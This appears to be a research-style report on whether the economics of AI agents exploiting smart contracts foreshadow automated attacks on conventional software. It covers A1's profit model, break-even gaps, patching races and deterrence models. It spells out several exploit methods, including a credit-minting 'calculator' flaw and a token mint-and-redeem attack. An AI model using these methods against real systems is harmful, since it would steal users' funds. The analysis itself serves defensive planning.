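# What smart contract exploit economics imply for defending conventional critical software

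## The two kinds of software and the claim that one foreshadows the other

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves digital assets by its own rules. A blockchain is a public ledger kept by many independent computers, which agree on each new entry and each keep a copy, so it needs no bank or other central operator. Smart contracts can run lending, trading and similar services in place of a financial company. These services are called decentralized finance, or DeFi. Conventional software means software that does not run on a blockchain, such as operating systems, browsers, payment systems and device firmware. It is critical if its failure would endanger safety, money or essential services.

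Both kinds of software have vulnerabilities, flaws that let someone break a program's intended rules. An exploit is a working procedure that uses such a flaw to gain money, access or control. AI models can now find vulnerabilities and write exploits with little human help. In DeFi, a researcher can run an exploit on a copy of the blockchain and count the dollars it would have taken. Some researchers treat these sums as a warning for conventional software. If they are right, the people who defend a browser or a payment system could watch DeFi to judge when to patch faster, what to contain and which code to prove correct.

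### Smart contracts and DeFi

Most of the examples come from Ethereum, the blockchain that Vitalik Buterin proposed in 2014, or from blockchains compatible with it. *Introduction to smart contracts*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, uses Nick Szabo's comparison of a smart contract to a vending machine, which dispenses a snack for the right money and selection without a shopkeeper. A smart contract is code and data at an address on the blockchain, and it has its own balance. Anyone can write one and put it on the blockchain, and anyone can then use its public functions by sending a transaction, a signed instruction that the network carries out for a fee. By default nobody can delete the contract afterwards, and nobody can reverse a transaction.

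Contracts can also call one another. A lending service may rely on a second contract for prices and a third for trading, and Gervais and Zhou warn in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (2025) that such combinations can amplify security risks. The programs are small, but the sums at stake are large. Ethereum caps a single contract at 24 kilobytes of code, and DeFi services held $83.95 billion on October 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *DeFi TVL Hits Lowest Since Aug. 21* (2026).

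Every contract's compiled code is public. *Formal Specification, Verification, and Synthesis* (Tripakis, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, points out that Ethereum does not require developers to publish the readable source, but many do. They post it on a blockchain explorer, a website for looking up contracts and transactions. The industry calls such a contract "verified", even if nobody has proved anything about the code, so "source-published" is a safer term.

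### From a flaw to a payout

Suppose a contract holds 500 ether (Ethereum's currency) of its users' pooled savings and keeps a table of how much each user has paid in. The developer adds a function that should only show callers what their balance would be if they paid in one more ether. By mistake, it also saves that balance in the table, so every call credits the caller with an ether that nobody paid in.

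An attacker reads the source and notices that a function with a harmless name writes to the table. In Solidity, the usual language for Ethereum contracts, the word "view" marks a function that reads stored data without changing it, according to the developer guide for Base, another blockchain. This developer left the word out. The attacker copies the blockchain's current state to a private machine and rehearses the attack there without risk. The attacker then writes a small contract that calls the function 500 times and requests a withdrawal of 500 ether, all in one transaction. The pool's code finds 500 in the attacker's table entry and pays out that amount.

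A transaction on Ethereum either completes or leaves everything as it was, so a failed attempt costs the attacker only the fee. Tripakis puts the fee for a simple transaction at about 10 cents, with ether at $4,500. A loop of 500 calls would cost more, but still only dollars, and the 500 ether would be worth $2.25 million at the same price. The attack requires no stolen password or deception, and the network processes it as an ordinary transaction signed with the attacker's own key.

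The example is close to a real case. In October 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a study for the AI developer Anthropic, set AI agents to search recently deployed contracts that had no known vulnerabilities. The agents found a token whose developers had added a public "calculator" for estimating rewards but had forgotten the word "view", which would have made it read-only. Each call therefore credited the caller with extra tokens. These were a minor token and not ether, so the agent had to sell them, which it did on a simulated blockchain, through decentralized exchanges, for about $2,500. At the peak of trading the previous June, when the exchanges held more of other people's money, the same flaw could have yielded nearly $19,000. The developers never answered the researchers' warning, and an anonymous well-meaning hacker moved the funds to safety and returned them to their owners.

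An attack on a contract often stalls at that sale. Gervais and Zhou traced an AI agent's attack on a token called sgETH, whose code let anyone take over ownership and with it the right to create new tokens. The agent's first attempt failed because it lacked the right permission. On its second, it took ownership but could not sell the new tokens because no exchange offered a route from sgETH to ether. On its third, it redeemed them through the service's own withdrawal function and received 2.36 ether. A real attacker met the same limit on a larger scale at Fusionist, a blockchain gaming project. White reports in *Fusionist exploited for $1.87 million* that the attacker created around 10 quadrillion tokens and cashed out roughly $1 million while the price fell to fractions of a cent. An attacker can create tokens for almost nothing but can take only what buyers have left in the exchanges.

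Other flaws let an attacker take money directly. In October 2026 the security firm SlowMist logged an attack on a lending pool whose code wrongly treated a scheduled repayment as received. The error restored about $1.013 million of borrowing capacity, and the attacker borrowed the same amount again. A day earlier, SlowMist recorded the loss of about $398,000 from 29 users' wallets at the prediction market Predict.fun. The thief had the owners' private keys and did not exploit any of the service's contracts. This is key compromise, the theft or misuse of the secret keys that authorize transactions. It does not require a flaw in a contract, and both research teams leave it out of their experiments.

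### The longer path in conventional software

Xiao and colleagues liken the calculator flaw to a balance page that adds money each time someone looks at it. If a bank's mobile app had such a page, an attacker's balance would grow just as quickly. But the attacker would need an account, normally in a real name, and would have to get the money past transfer limits and fraud checks to somewhere the bank could not recall it.

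Most conventional targets hold no balance. One example is V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome and several other browsers. An attacker who finds a flaw in V8 can usually make it crash, and a file that does so is called a proof-of-concept because it shows that the flaw is real and reachable. A working exploit takes much more work. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark, ExploitBench, that divides this work into 16 capabilities on five levels. After triggering the flaw, the attacker uses it to gain small, reliable abilities, such as reading or altering a chosen piece of memory. V8 confines web pages' data to a walled-off region of memory called a sandbox, so the attacker must next escape the sandbox and then make V8 run code of the attacker's choice.

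All of this gives the attacker control of roughly one browser tab. Reaching the rest of the computer means getting through further barriers, which may take a second vulnerability, for instance in the operating system's kernel. The attacker must then find something valuable, such as a company's customer records or the credentials for its payment system, and turn it into money through fraud, extortion or a sale. A victim of extortion may refuse to pay. The exploit may also crash the program and reveal the intrusion. Cheng and colleagues note that attackers may get just one attempt, which is why a stable exploit is worth more than an erratic one. The attacker of the savings pool didn't have this problem, having rehearsed on an exact copy of the target.

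Many conventional attackers skip the early stages. According to Anthropic's summary of its June 2026 work on already public vulnerabilities, much real-world harm comes from those that only some users have patched. In those cases someone else has found the flaw, and the attacker works backwards from the patch. Spies may stop once they reach the information, without turning it into money. The length of the path therefore varies widely within conventional software. In DeFi, public code and direct payout shorten it, while code that can't be changed and links between contracts affect how far the damage spreads and whether anyone can repair the flaw in time.

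### Specification and proof

An ordinary test of the savings pool would deposit ten ether, withdraw ten, and pass. To catch the flaw, the developer would have had to think of making an enquiry after the deposit and then withdrawing eleven.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do or never do. For the pool, one useful line would be *no user can withdraw more than they deposited*. *Formal verification of smart contracts*, also from Ethereum's documentation, uses the term invariant for a statement like this, which must hold in every possible circumstance. Unlike testing, which tries only some inputs, a proof covers them all. Here the proof would fail, because one enquiry followed by one withdrawal takes out an ether that the caller never paid in.

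A proof is only as good as its specification, according to the same page, and this one-line property shows why. A pool that never paid anybody would satisfy it. Users also need a guarantee that they can get their money out, which requires a separate proof. If the pool paid interest, a correct program would violate the property. The developer would have to change it to "more than they deposited plus the interest due", and a mistake in the interest formula could then end up in the specification too. The method is the same for conventional software, but nobody can state everything a browser must never do in one line.

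### What "leading indicator" could mean

Xiao and colleagues argue that attacks on smart contracts and on conventional software require similar core skills, such as following a program's logic and testing its edge cases. They therefore treat the money AI agents can take from contracts, $4.6 million in one of their simulations, as a "concrete lower bound" on the economic impact of the agents' wider abilities. They also expect that open-source code, including smart contracts, may be the first to face large-scale automated attacks, followed by closed-source software as agents get better at reconstructing a program's logic from its compiled form.

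The lower bound means only that if a model can take a given sum from contracts, the harm it could do across all software is at least that sum. It doesn't indicate when attacks on conventional software will become profitable, since it would hold even if they had been profitable for years or never were. The claim about open code does concern timing, but it separates open source software from closed source software, rather than smart contracts from conventional software. The Linux kernel and most of Chrome are also open source, so on this account they would be exposed at the same time as smart contracts, not later.

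In May 2026 Manuel Araoz, the head of a crypto security firm, declared all of DeFi unsafe. PYMNTS's *Security Chief Warns of AI's Outsized Threat to DeFi* quotes his reasoning that defenders must fix every bug, while an attacker needs only one exploit to steal funds. This imbalance exists in any software, but in this argument DeFi differs in that the exploit lets the attacker steal funds.

A leading indicator is a measure that both changes before another and helps predict it. In DeFi, the term can refer to skill, profit or losses, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

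If the claim is about skill, it means that AI models learn to attack contracts before they learn to attack conventional software. It would be supported if one generation of models exploited contracts reliably but failed on browsers and kernels, and a later generation, after a fairly regular interval, succeeded on both. It would be weakened if both abilities arrived in the same generation or the conventional one came first. Cheng and colleagues tested Anthropic's models on all three kinds of target, but the comparison isn't clean because the tests differ. In the contract test the model has to find the flaw itself, while in the browser and kernel tests it is given information about the flaw and has to build the exploit. Finding flaws should be considered separately anyway. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that, roughly a month after the project began, the company and about 50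 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important conventional software. This leaves little room for a continuing lead in finding contract flaws, though there may still be one in exploiting them.

On profit, the claim is that automated attacks become profitable in DeFi first and elsewhere only later. It would gain support if scanning contracts was profitable at a time when spending the same money on conventional targets was not, and if conventional attacks then became profitable as models got cheaper. It would lose support if criminals using AI were already making money from conventional software, for example from published flaws that cost little to exploit. The claim is hard to test for conventional software because no public ledger shows what a browser flaw is worth. Xiao and colleagues turned to contracts precisely because estimates for other software depend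 on speculative modelling. Profitability would also be a poor guide to the behaviour of spies and saboteurs, who do not need an attack to pay for itself.

**Losses.** On this reading, which is closest to the everyday idea of an early warning, thefts rise in DeFi and damage from attacks on conventional software rises some time later. A repeated pattern with a similar delay would support it. Simultaneous rises would count against it, and so would falling DeFi losses while attacks elsewhere increased. Anyone who holds this view should name the delay in advance, because otherwise no quiet year could refute it. Total crypto losses are a poor measure of attacks on code because they include wallet breaches. *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) reports that such breaches made up $207.6 million of the $268.2 million in losses that the security firm CertiK counted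 for November 2026. The relevant measure is losses from contract flaws alone, relative to the amount of money in DeFi at the time, since thefts can fall simply because depositors have left.

The readings also differ in how much warning they would give a defender. A lead in skill could show up in laboratory tests before criminals had used the new ability, which might leave months for repairs. Rising losses are a later signal, because by the time they are recorded, attackers already have working tools and some may have moved on to other targets.

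## Economic models of automated attack and defence

To claim that automated attacks become profitable in DeFi, one must be able to calculate their profit. Gervais and Zhou provide a formula for smart contracts, with most of its terms measured on real thefts. Nobody has a comparable set of measurements for conventional software, but the formula shows which ones are missing.

### The profit model behind A1

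Gervais and Zhou's system, A1, pairs a language model with tools for reading contracts and testing exploits on a copy of the blockchain. A1 counts an exploit as a success only if the attacking account ends with more of the blockchain's currency than it started with. For someone who scans one contract after another, the expected profit per contract is

Π = ρ · P(τ ≤ W − d) · S · R − C

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
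|---|---|---|
| ρ | Incidence rate: the share of scanned contracts that contain an exploitable vulnerability | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |
| W | Attack window: the time between a vulnerability's appearance in deployed code and its exploitation or repair | varies |
| d | Delay before the scanner starts on the contract | none |
| τ | Time the analysis takes | 34 minutes on average |
| P(τ ≤ W − d) | Chance that the analysis finishes before the window closes | 85.9% |
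| S | Chance that the model produces a working exploit for a vulnerable contract | 54.2% |
| R | Exploit revenue, with a cap of $20,000 | $20,000 |
| C | Cost of analysing one contract | $6.59 |

The values are for o3-pro, the OpenAI model that did best in the mid-2025 tests. The cost is the average model fee of $3.59 plus $3 for infrastructure. Gervais and Zhou use the 95th percentile of the fees instead of the average, so their figure should be somewhat higher.

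With these values, the expected revenue per contract is 0.001 × 0.859 × 0.542 × $20,000, or $9.31, and the expected profit is $2.72. Scanning 1,000 contracts costs $6,590. On average, one of them is vulnerable, and the attacker has a 47% chance of taking $20,000 from it. An attacker who stops after 1,000 scans has about a 63% chance of taking nothing, and so needs cash reserves even when the expected profit is positive.

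The $20,000 value for R is generous. A1's best results on the 26 contracts it broke average about $359,000, almost entirely because of one exploit worth $8.59 million. Capping that average gives an R of $20,000, but capping each exploit before averaging gives only about $9,100. At an incidence rate of 0.1%, the same scan makes a profit with the higher value but loses $2.34 per contract with the lower one.

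Gervais and Zhou estimated attack windows from past thefts. For each theft, they searched the blockchain's history for the first block at which their exploit would have worked, then measured the time from that block to the real attack. The method worked for 19 of their 36 incidents. They then paired running times with windows at random 100,000 times and counted how often the analysis would have finished before the window closed. Most of the windows (83%) lasted more than an hour. They write that half lasted more than 24 days, but their simulation fits 24 hours much better. With a delay of one day, o3-pro's chance of both finishing in time and producing an exploit is 27.0%. Dividing that by its 54.2% success rate implies that about half the windows were still open after one day, and the same calculation gives 39% after seven days.

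A similar error makes delay look more damaging than it is. The abstract reports a fall from 86–89% with no delay to 6–21% after a week, but only the second range accounts for the model's failures to produce an exploit. When both figures account for those failures, o3-pro falls from 46.5% to 21.0%.

Gervais and Zhou give two different incidence rates at which o3-pro stays profitable even with a 30-day delay, 0.1% in the text and 0.6% in the caption of their profit chart. The figures above show that the caption must be right, or at least much closer. At 0.1%, the expected revenue after a delay of only seven days is at most 0.001 × 0.21 × $20,000, or $4.20, which doesn't cover the cost, and a longer delay can only lower it. At 0.6%, the revenue after seven days would be $25.20, which leaves room for a further decline by day 30.

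The windows come from a period when people carried out most attacks. Gervais and Zhou accept that past data would no longer apply if attackers also had A1. The windows also come only from flaws that somebody exploited. P is therefore the term most likely to be out of date, and measuring new windows regularly would be useful. If windows in DeFi shrank from days to minutes while the incidence rate stayed the same, it would suggest automated scanners had arrived, and total losses might not show it for some time.

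### Where the tenfold gap comes from

The study's best-known result is that attackers break even on exploits worth $6,000, while defenders need exploits worth $60,000. At the break-even value, the expected return from scanning equals its cost.

For this calculation Gervais and Zhou drop most of the terms above. Attackers and defenders both have A1, both pay $3 per scan, and each wins the race to a given flaw half the time. A successful attacker takes the full value of the exploit. A successful defender reports the flaw and collects a bounty, a reward from the project, of 10% of that value. At an incidence rate of 0.1%, the break-even values are:

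- attacker: 2 × $3 ÷ 0.001 = $6,000
- defender: 2 × $3 ÷ (0.1 × 0.001) = $60,000

The tenfold gap is the reciprocal of the bounty rate, so a bounty of 25% would make it fourfold. The scanning cost, the incidence rate and the model's skill affect both sides equally and cancel out of the ratio. They do affect the two dollar figures, which are too low. The calculation assumes that the model always succeeds on a vulnerable contract, and its $3 fee is less than o3-pro's average. With a fee of $3.59 and a success rate of 54.2%, the break-even values rise to about $13,200 and $132,000.

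The ten-to-one ratio changes only if the two sides differ in something besides the reward. If defenders won four races out of five, perhaps because they scanned new contracts first, the ratio would fall to 2.5. If attackers lost half their takings while laundering them, it would fall to five. Gervais and Zhou note that winners can also reinvest, which would widen the gap. A $100,000 exploit would pay for about 33,000 more scans, while the $10,000 bounty for the same flaw would pay for about 3,300.

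Even taken at face value, the gap matters only for contracts with between $6,000 and $60,000 at stake, because scanning is profitable for neither side below that range and for both above it. Most critical software is far above it. Attackers and defenders both have reason to look for an important flaw in an operating system, so a lack of incentive to scan is unlikely to leave the system exposed.

The gap also disappears for a defender who owns the money. If the owner of the $2.25 million savings pool in the earlier example runs A1 before launch, there is no race to win. At the same incidence and success rates, the scan costs $6.59 and saves an expected $1,220. An outside researcher who wins half the races for a 10% bounty can expect about $61 from the same scan, which is still profitable but only a twentieth of what the scan is worth to the owner. Gervais and Zhou suggest offering A1 directly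 to project owners, as well as raising bounties or making defensive scans cheaper. On these figures, the direct offer is the obvious first step.

Vendors of conventional software often don't bear the losses caused by flaws in their products. If a flaw in an accounting program lets thieves into customers' systems, the customers bear most of the loss. Suppose the vendor bears 2% of it, through refunds and lost sales. That 2% replaces the 10% bounty in the formula, and the vendor breaks even only on flaws that would do at least $300,000 of damage. A bank that writes and runs its own payment system bears most of the loss, so its position is close to that of the pool's owner. The tenfold figure therefore doesn't carry over to conventional software, but the same reasoning applies once the defender's share of the loss is known.

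How much a criminal could make from a vulnerability in conventional software is hard to observe. Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025) tests AI agents on detecting, exploiting and patching 40 vulnerabilities in 25 open-source systems, for which the projects had paid bounties. The awards show what each project paid for a report, not what a criminal could have made. Bounties do show how much defenders are willing to spend. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro report in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) that Google's reward programme paid out more than $17 million in 2025, over 40% more than in 2024. They expect such programmes to pay less for a bare suspicion and more for a report with a reliable reproduction and a tested fix, because AI makes suspicions easy to generate.

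### Adding the cost of turning access into money

A1's formula stops at exploit revenue because a broken contract pays the attacker directly. For other software, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple account of an attack's value. They multiply the profit per victim by the number of victims and subtract the cost of finding the vulnerability and developing the exploit. The cost of turning access into money is hidden in the profit per victim. Bringing it into the open and joining the two formulas gives

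Π = ρ · P · S · n · (q · R − M) − C

where n is the number of victims the attacker can reach with one exploit, q is the chance of getting money out of each, and M is the cost of trying. This combined formula is an illustration and nobody has fitted it to data. The values of n, q and M below are invented, and the rest come from the A1 example.

For a smart contract, n and q are 1 and M is zero, which gives the profit of $2.72 again. Now suppose that access to a company's network yields $20,000, but only one attempt in ten succeeds and each attempt costs $500 for things such as negotiation and money laundering. A victim is worth $1,500 to the attacker on average. The expected revenue per scan falls to 70 cents, and the attacker loses an average of $5.89 per scan. With a single victim, the payout would have to reach about $146,500 for the attacker to break even.

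But a contract can usually be emptied only once, whereas an exploit for conventional software works on every unpatched copy. In this example, ten victims are enough to break even, and 20 give a profit of $7.38 per scan, more than the contract does. Conventional attacks could therefore become profitable before attacks on contracts if enough people use the program, despite the extra steps needed to turn access into money.

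Carlini and colleagues use the number of victims to explain why criminals have concentrated on popular software. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not 1,000 times cheaper. They expect AI to change this by finding simple flaws in thousands of less popular programs, where exploits used to cost too much to develop for the few victims available. The risk would then grow most for obscure programs, such as the firmware of a little-known network device, rather than for browsers and operating systems, which already get the most attention.

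AI also makes it cheaper to get money out of a victim. Carlini and colleagues had language models search half a million Enron emails for passwords and other secrets. One model found over 600 passwords, and more than 95% of its hits were correct. A conventional tool found slightly more than 300, with just under 70% correct. Searching the whole collection cost $60 to $100 with the models and $1.50 with the conventional tool, so the better search would pay for itself if each password were worth more than 40 cents. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype in which a language model runs an extortion attack from start to finish for about $0.70 in model fees.

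Lowering M makes the biggest difference for small victims. If an attempt on a household has the same 10% chance of yielding $4,000, it is worth $400 on average but costs $500, so the attacker has no reason to try. At a cost of $0.70, the expected profit is $399 per attempt, and 36 such households would cover the cost of the search. The true cost is higher because the $0.70 leaves out servers, payment channels and laundering, but it would have to stay above $400 to protect these victims.

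Two of the terms fit large programs badly. An incidence rate makes sense for thousands of small contracts, but a browser almost certainly contains some exploitable flaw, so ρ would have to refer to one component or one run of the search. C would also be far above $6.59 for a program of that size. A positive profit isn't enough to predict an attack because, as Pesoli and colleagues note, attackers choose the cheapest reliable path, which may be a stolen password, a bribed insider or a flaw that someone else has already published. A defender using the formula has to compare the new attack with those alternatives.

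### What a fix costs

So far the formulas give a defender who finds a flaw first full credit for having stopped the attack. For a vendor, finding the flaw is only the start of remediation, the work from a confirmed vulnerability to a fix running on users' systems. Pesoli and colleagues divide the cost of a search for flaws into five parts:

- generating candidate reports, which are suspicions that a flaw may exist
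- validating them, including reproducing the flaw and discarding duplicates
- proving impact, when the defender needs to know how dangerous the flaw is
- preparing the fix, with tests and an explanation for reviewers
- triage, in which the maintainers set priorities, review the change and release it

Every candidate flaw costs money to validate, including the false ones, but preparation, triage and proof of impact apply only to confirmed flaws. The cost of an accepted fix is the total cost of generation, validation, preparation and triage, divided by the number of confirmed flaws. Proof of impact adds to this cost if the maintainers ask for it.

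In a hypothetical example, a model produces 100 reports for $2,000, and 20 of them are real. An expert who costs $150 an hour spends one hour validating each report, then six hours preparing a fix and five hours on triage for each real flaw. The total is $50,000, or $2,500 per fix. Halving the model's price saves $50 per fix. If a cheaper model instead produces 1,000 reports for the same $2,000 but only 5% are real, validation alone costs $150,000. The defender fixes 50 flaws instead of 20, but each fix costs $4,690. The total rises almost fivefold to $234,500, nearly all of it for expert time.

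Public figures are roughly consistent with this. Anthropic submitted 112 reports on Firefox, and Mozilla accepted 22. Using assumed hours and wages, Pesoli and colleagues estimate that validation cost between $255 and $2,545 per accepted flaw. They also warn against quoting only the cost of the successful run. A run that found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000, and nobody could have identified it beforehand. Likewise, if 0.1% of contracts are vulnerable, A1's $3 scans cost about $3,000 for each vulnerable contract.

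DeFi is a poor guide to what securing conventional software costs beyond running the model. When A1 runs an exploit on a copy of the blockchain and the balance rises, that run both validates the flaw and proves its impact, at almost no extra cost. When conventional software crashes, an expert must still work out whether an attacker could use the flaw. A vendor that bases its AI-assisted security budget on the price of contract scans will therefore set aside too little for expert review. The problem is worse in open-source projects, where whoever runs the model pays to generate findings but unpaid maintainers have to check them. Pesoli and colleagues want companies that depend on such a project to validate their findings and write the patches before reporting anything.

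Their equations are bookkeeping and don't predict how wages, bounties or the supply of reports will respond. To fill them in, a company would have to publish the number of raw, submitted and accepted reports, the hours spent at each stage, the cost of failed runs and the state of each patch. Most public announcements give only a count of flaws and a few examples. Companies also have less reason to publicise a failed campaign, so the published costs are probably biased low.

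### When discovery holds back patching

Pesoli and colleagues count hours and dollars but leave out the attackers working at the same time. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models the race between attackers and defenders with a queue. New flaws appear at random at a steady average rate. The defender takes a random time to discover each flaw and patches them in the order they were discovered. Meanwhile, attackers find the flaws too. Each active attacker attracts others, for instance by sharing tools, and leaves after using the exploit. This kind of population growth is called a branching process.

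The expected number of exploits per flaw depends on three rates: the defender's discovery rate, the effective patching rate (the rate at which the defender can patch minus the rate at which new flaws arrive), and attacker growth (the rate at which each attacker draws in others minus the rate at which attackers leave). The expected number is finite only if attacker growth is below both of the defender's rates. If attacker growth exceeds either one, the few flaws that stay open for a very long time attract so many attackers that the average is infinite.

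In the paper's example, the number of attackers grows at a rate of 0.15, the discovery rate is 0.25 and the effective patching rate is 0.20. Each flaw is exploited 34 times on average. AI then doubles the defender's discovery rate to 0.50 and gross patching rate from 1 to 2. Because flaws still arrive at 0.8, effective patching rises sixfold to 1.20. AI also doubles the rate at which attackers draw in others, from 0.4 to 0.8. Because attackers still leave at 0.25, their growth rate rises to 0.55. This exceeds the discovery rate, so the expected number of exploits has no limit, even though the defender patches much faster than before.

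Even when attackers don't use AI, faster patching alone can prevent only some exploits. If patching were instant in the original example, the same equations would give four exploits per flaw instead of 34, and those four would happen before the defender knew about the flaw. Cosandal and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed total of discovery and patching capacity, the best split makes the discovery rate equal to the effective patching rate. A company with a long backlog of known flaws should therefore spend on patching, and one that usually learns of flaws from its attackers should spend on discovery. The proof assumes that a unit of discovery costs the same as a unit of patching, which may be far from true.

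Two other assumptions matter more. The model assumes that flaws arrive no faster after AI than before, although AI also writes new code. It also assumes that the supply of attackers and victims never runs out, which is why the average can become infinite. In a second version by Cosandal and colleagues, attackers lose interest over time and the average stays finite. Their simulations of at least a million flaws agree with the equations, but this checks only the algebra. Testing the assumptions would require four dates for each flaw (when it entered the code, when the defender learned of it, when the first attack came and when the patch went out) and a count of attacks over time. Vendors have most of these dates and could use them to estimate their own discovery and patching rates. Attack counts are scarcer, because many victims never notice or report an intrusion.

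The model suits a published flaw in widely used software, where successive groups attack machines that remain unpatched. It suits smart contracts less well, because the first successful attacker often leaves nothing for a second. The outcome for a contract depends on whether the defender finds the flaw before any attacker does, and additional attackers affect only how soon the first attack succeeds.

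### Paying to deter an attacker

In the queue model, attackers keep coming whatever the defender does. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) allows them to give up. In a Stackelberg model, one side commits first, and the other sees the commitment and responds. Here the defender first buys a discovery rate (the speed of finding flaws before an attack) and a repair rate (the speed of ending a compromise). The attacker then decides how much effort to put into searching. If the attacker finds the flaw first, the attacker earns money for as long as the compromise lasts.

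The attacker's best choice is to make no effort at all when

discovery rate × repair rate ≥ v · r ÷ c

where v is the attacker's gain per unit of time, r is the speed at which one unit of effort finds flaws, and c is the cost of that unit. In Majumdar and Chavan's basic example, v is 4 and everything else is 1. The threshold is 4 and the defender's product is only 1, so the attacker searches and gets in half the time. To deter the attack, the defender could quadruple the discovery rate or double both rates. If AI then halves the cost of searching, the threshold rises to 8. A defender who has bought nothing extra is now compromised 65% of the time.

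Deterrence may cost more than it saves. In the same example, where the defender loses 8 per unit of time, deterrence is worth buying only if an extra unit of discovery costs no more than 1, or an extra unit of repair speed no more than 0.25. If discovery costs 1.5 and repair speed costs 2, the best plan is to buy a little of both and accept that the system will be compromised in one case out of three. When attacks cost an eighth of the original amount, the best spending shifts towards repair. With discovery at 0.6 per unit and repair at 1.2, Majumdar and Chavan's defender puts all extra spending into repair. The total cost, including losses, is 4.10, compared with 6.57 for a defender who can buy only discovery.

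Stronger defence can lead attackers to try harder. In the basic example, raising the defender's discovery rate from 0.25 to 1 increases the attacker's search effort from 0.75 to 1, although the chance of a compromise drops from 75% to 50%. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) reaches a related result with a different model, in which the attacker's AI wears down the defender's. The attacker gains more from AI when the defender has invested more, because there is more to wear down. A rise in attempted attacks after a security investment is therefore weak evidence that the investment failed.

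Majumdar and Chavan built their model for attacks on AI systems, such as hidden instructions in a document, so applying it to ordinary software is an extrapolation. They chose its numbers for illustration. The model also assumes that the attacker can see how good the defence is, pays for the whole search in advance and cares only about money. Testing it would require records of attempted attacks on similar organisations before and after some of them sped up their repairs. If the model is right, attackers would move away from organisations that crossed the threshold. Estimates of v, r and c would have to come from seized criminal accounts or from experiments with AI agents on a fixed budget.

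For a comparison with DeFi, the model's most important assumption is that the attacker earns money over time. This fits a spy in a mail server or a criminal who rents out hijacked machines, but a thief who drains a contract takes everything in one transaction. If the attacker's gain in the same model is a fixed sum of 4, paid at once, the repair rate no longer affects deterrence, and only a discovery rate of 4 deters the attack. Quick repair after a compromise can be the best use of a company network's security budget, but it doesn't recover money that has already left. Instant payment systems resemble the contract more than the network in this respect, so their owners should put more of the budget into finding flaws before launch, or into delays and limits that make a theft take longer.

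## How public code and direct payout change attackers' returns

Public code makes a smart contract cheaper to search for vulnerabilities and an attack on it more likely to succeed, and direct payout saves the attacker the cost of turning access into money. Few conventional targets offer both advantages, so automated attacks may become profitable in DeFi before they do elsewhere. How much earlier depends on the conventional target, and for some targets there may be no delay.

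### What an attacker can see in advance

The public ledger holds each contract's bytecode (its compiled code), balance and stored data, along with every transaction sent to it. Old transactions are useful to an attacker because they contain inputs that the contract accepted. *Insecurity Through Obscurity* (Yang, Yaish and colleagues, 2025) describes SKANF, a non-AI search tool that traces the paths through a program to find ways for an outsider to take its tokens. When run on 6,554 contracts, SKANF flagged 738 as vulnerable starting from scratch and 1,046 starting from past transactions.

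Public balances also save attackers money by letting them rank contracts by what they hold and skip those that hold too little to cover the cost of a scan. A criminal who breaks into company networks can guess at a victim's wealth from its published accounts, but learns what the network holds only after getting in.

The closest conventional counterpart to a smart contract is an open-source library, shared code that many programs build on. Attackers can read the library as easily as a contract, and can install it and practise on it. But they can't copy a particular victim's installation, with its settings, its data and the people monitoring it. Any advantage that public code gives attackers of DeFi over attackers of open-source software is therefore in exploiting flaws against a chosen victim.

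A 2019 attack on the crypto exchange Coinbase shows the difference. Martin (2026), Coinbase's head of security, writes in *The AI arms race in cybersecurity has started. Most companies aren't ready* that the attackers spent weeks emailing employees from hijacked Cambridge University accounts. They then used two zero-days, vulnerabilities unknown to those responsible for fixing them, against the Firefox browser. Firefox is open source, so the attackers could test their exploits on their own machines, but they could not test the attack against Coinbase's alarms or staff beforehand. An employee reported the attack just as automated alerts went off, and the company caught it within hours, losing no customer funds.

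Martin argues that defenders usually know more about their own systems than attackers do, and that a strong AI model makes this knowledge more valuable. But in DeFi and open-source code, both sides start with the same information. A company that depends on open-source software therefore has reason to spend on monitoring and internal barriers, which attackers can't practice against, as well as on faster patching.

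Anyone with a copy of a closed-source program such as Windows can reverse engineer it, meaning work out its logic from the compiled code that customers receive. Schneier notes in *Responsible Disclosure for Cryptocurrency Security* that hackers routinely do this with Microsoft's patches. They compare the program before and after a patch to find the flaw that the patch repairs.

Conventional compiled software is harder to analyze than a contract. As Yang and colleagues explain, an Ethereum program can jump only to specially marked places, so a tool can list every possible destination. On the processors in ordinary computers and phones, a jump can lead to any address. A browser is also thousands of times larger than the biggest contract Ethereum allows. An AI model's success with contract bytecode is therefore only weak evidence that it could succeed with a large commercial program.

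Customers of a hosted service, such as webmail or a card processor, never receive the program, so an attacker can only send requests and study the replies. The operator can log, slow or block each request. An attacker who makes thousands of failed attempts therefore risks being detected or blocked, which isn't a risk when testing on a private copy of a blockchain.

| Target | Code | Current state | Rehearsal | DeFi's likely lead |
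|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart contract | Public, at least as bytecode | Public | On an exact copy | Not applicable |
| Open-source library | Public | Hidden in each installation | On the attacker's own installation | None in finding flaws, some in using them |
| Closed program sold to customers | Available in compiled form | Hidden in each installation | On the attacker's own installation | The extra time that reverse engineering takes |
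| Hosted service | Hidden | Hidden | Only against the live service | Possibly long, and attacks may never follow |

### When developers withhold the source

Contracts without published source code can be used to test how much protection secrecy gives. Yang and colleagues found that about 15% of the 50,000 most active Ethereum contracts lack published source. Their balances are just as public as those of other contracts, and a thief gets paid the same way, but their code is harder to read.

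Attackers have been doing that work for years. The 6,554 contracts in the SKANF study are trading bots without published source code that compete to profit from brief price differences on the blockchain. Yang and colleagues searched the bots' transactions from January 2021 to May 2025 and confirmed 104 attacks, which caused about $2.76 million in total losses. Only three of the attacks had become public. The researchers looked for one narrow pattern, so they probably missed other attacks. Of the 36 bots that lost money, 14 had code obfuscated to hide the order in which its instructions run.

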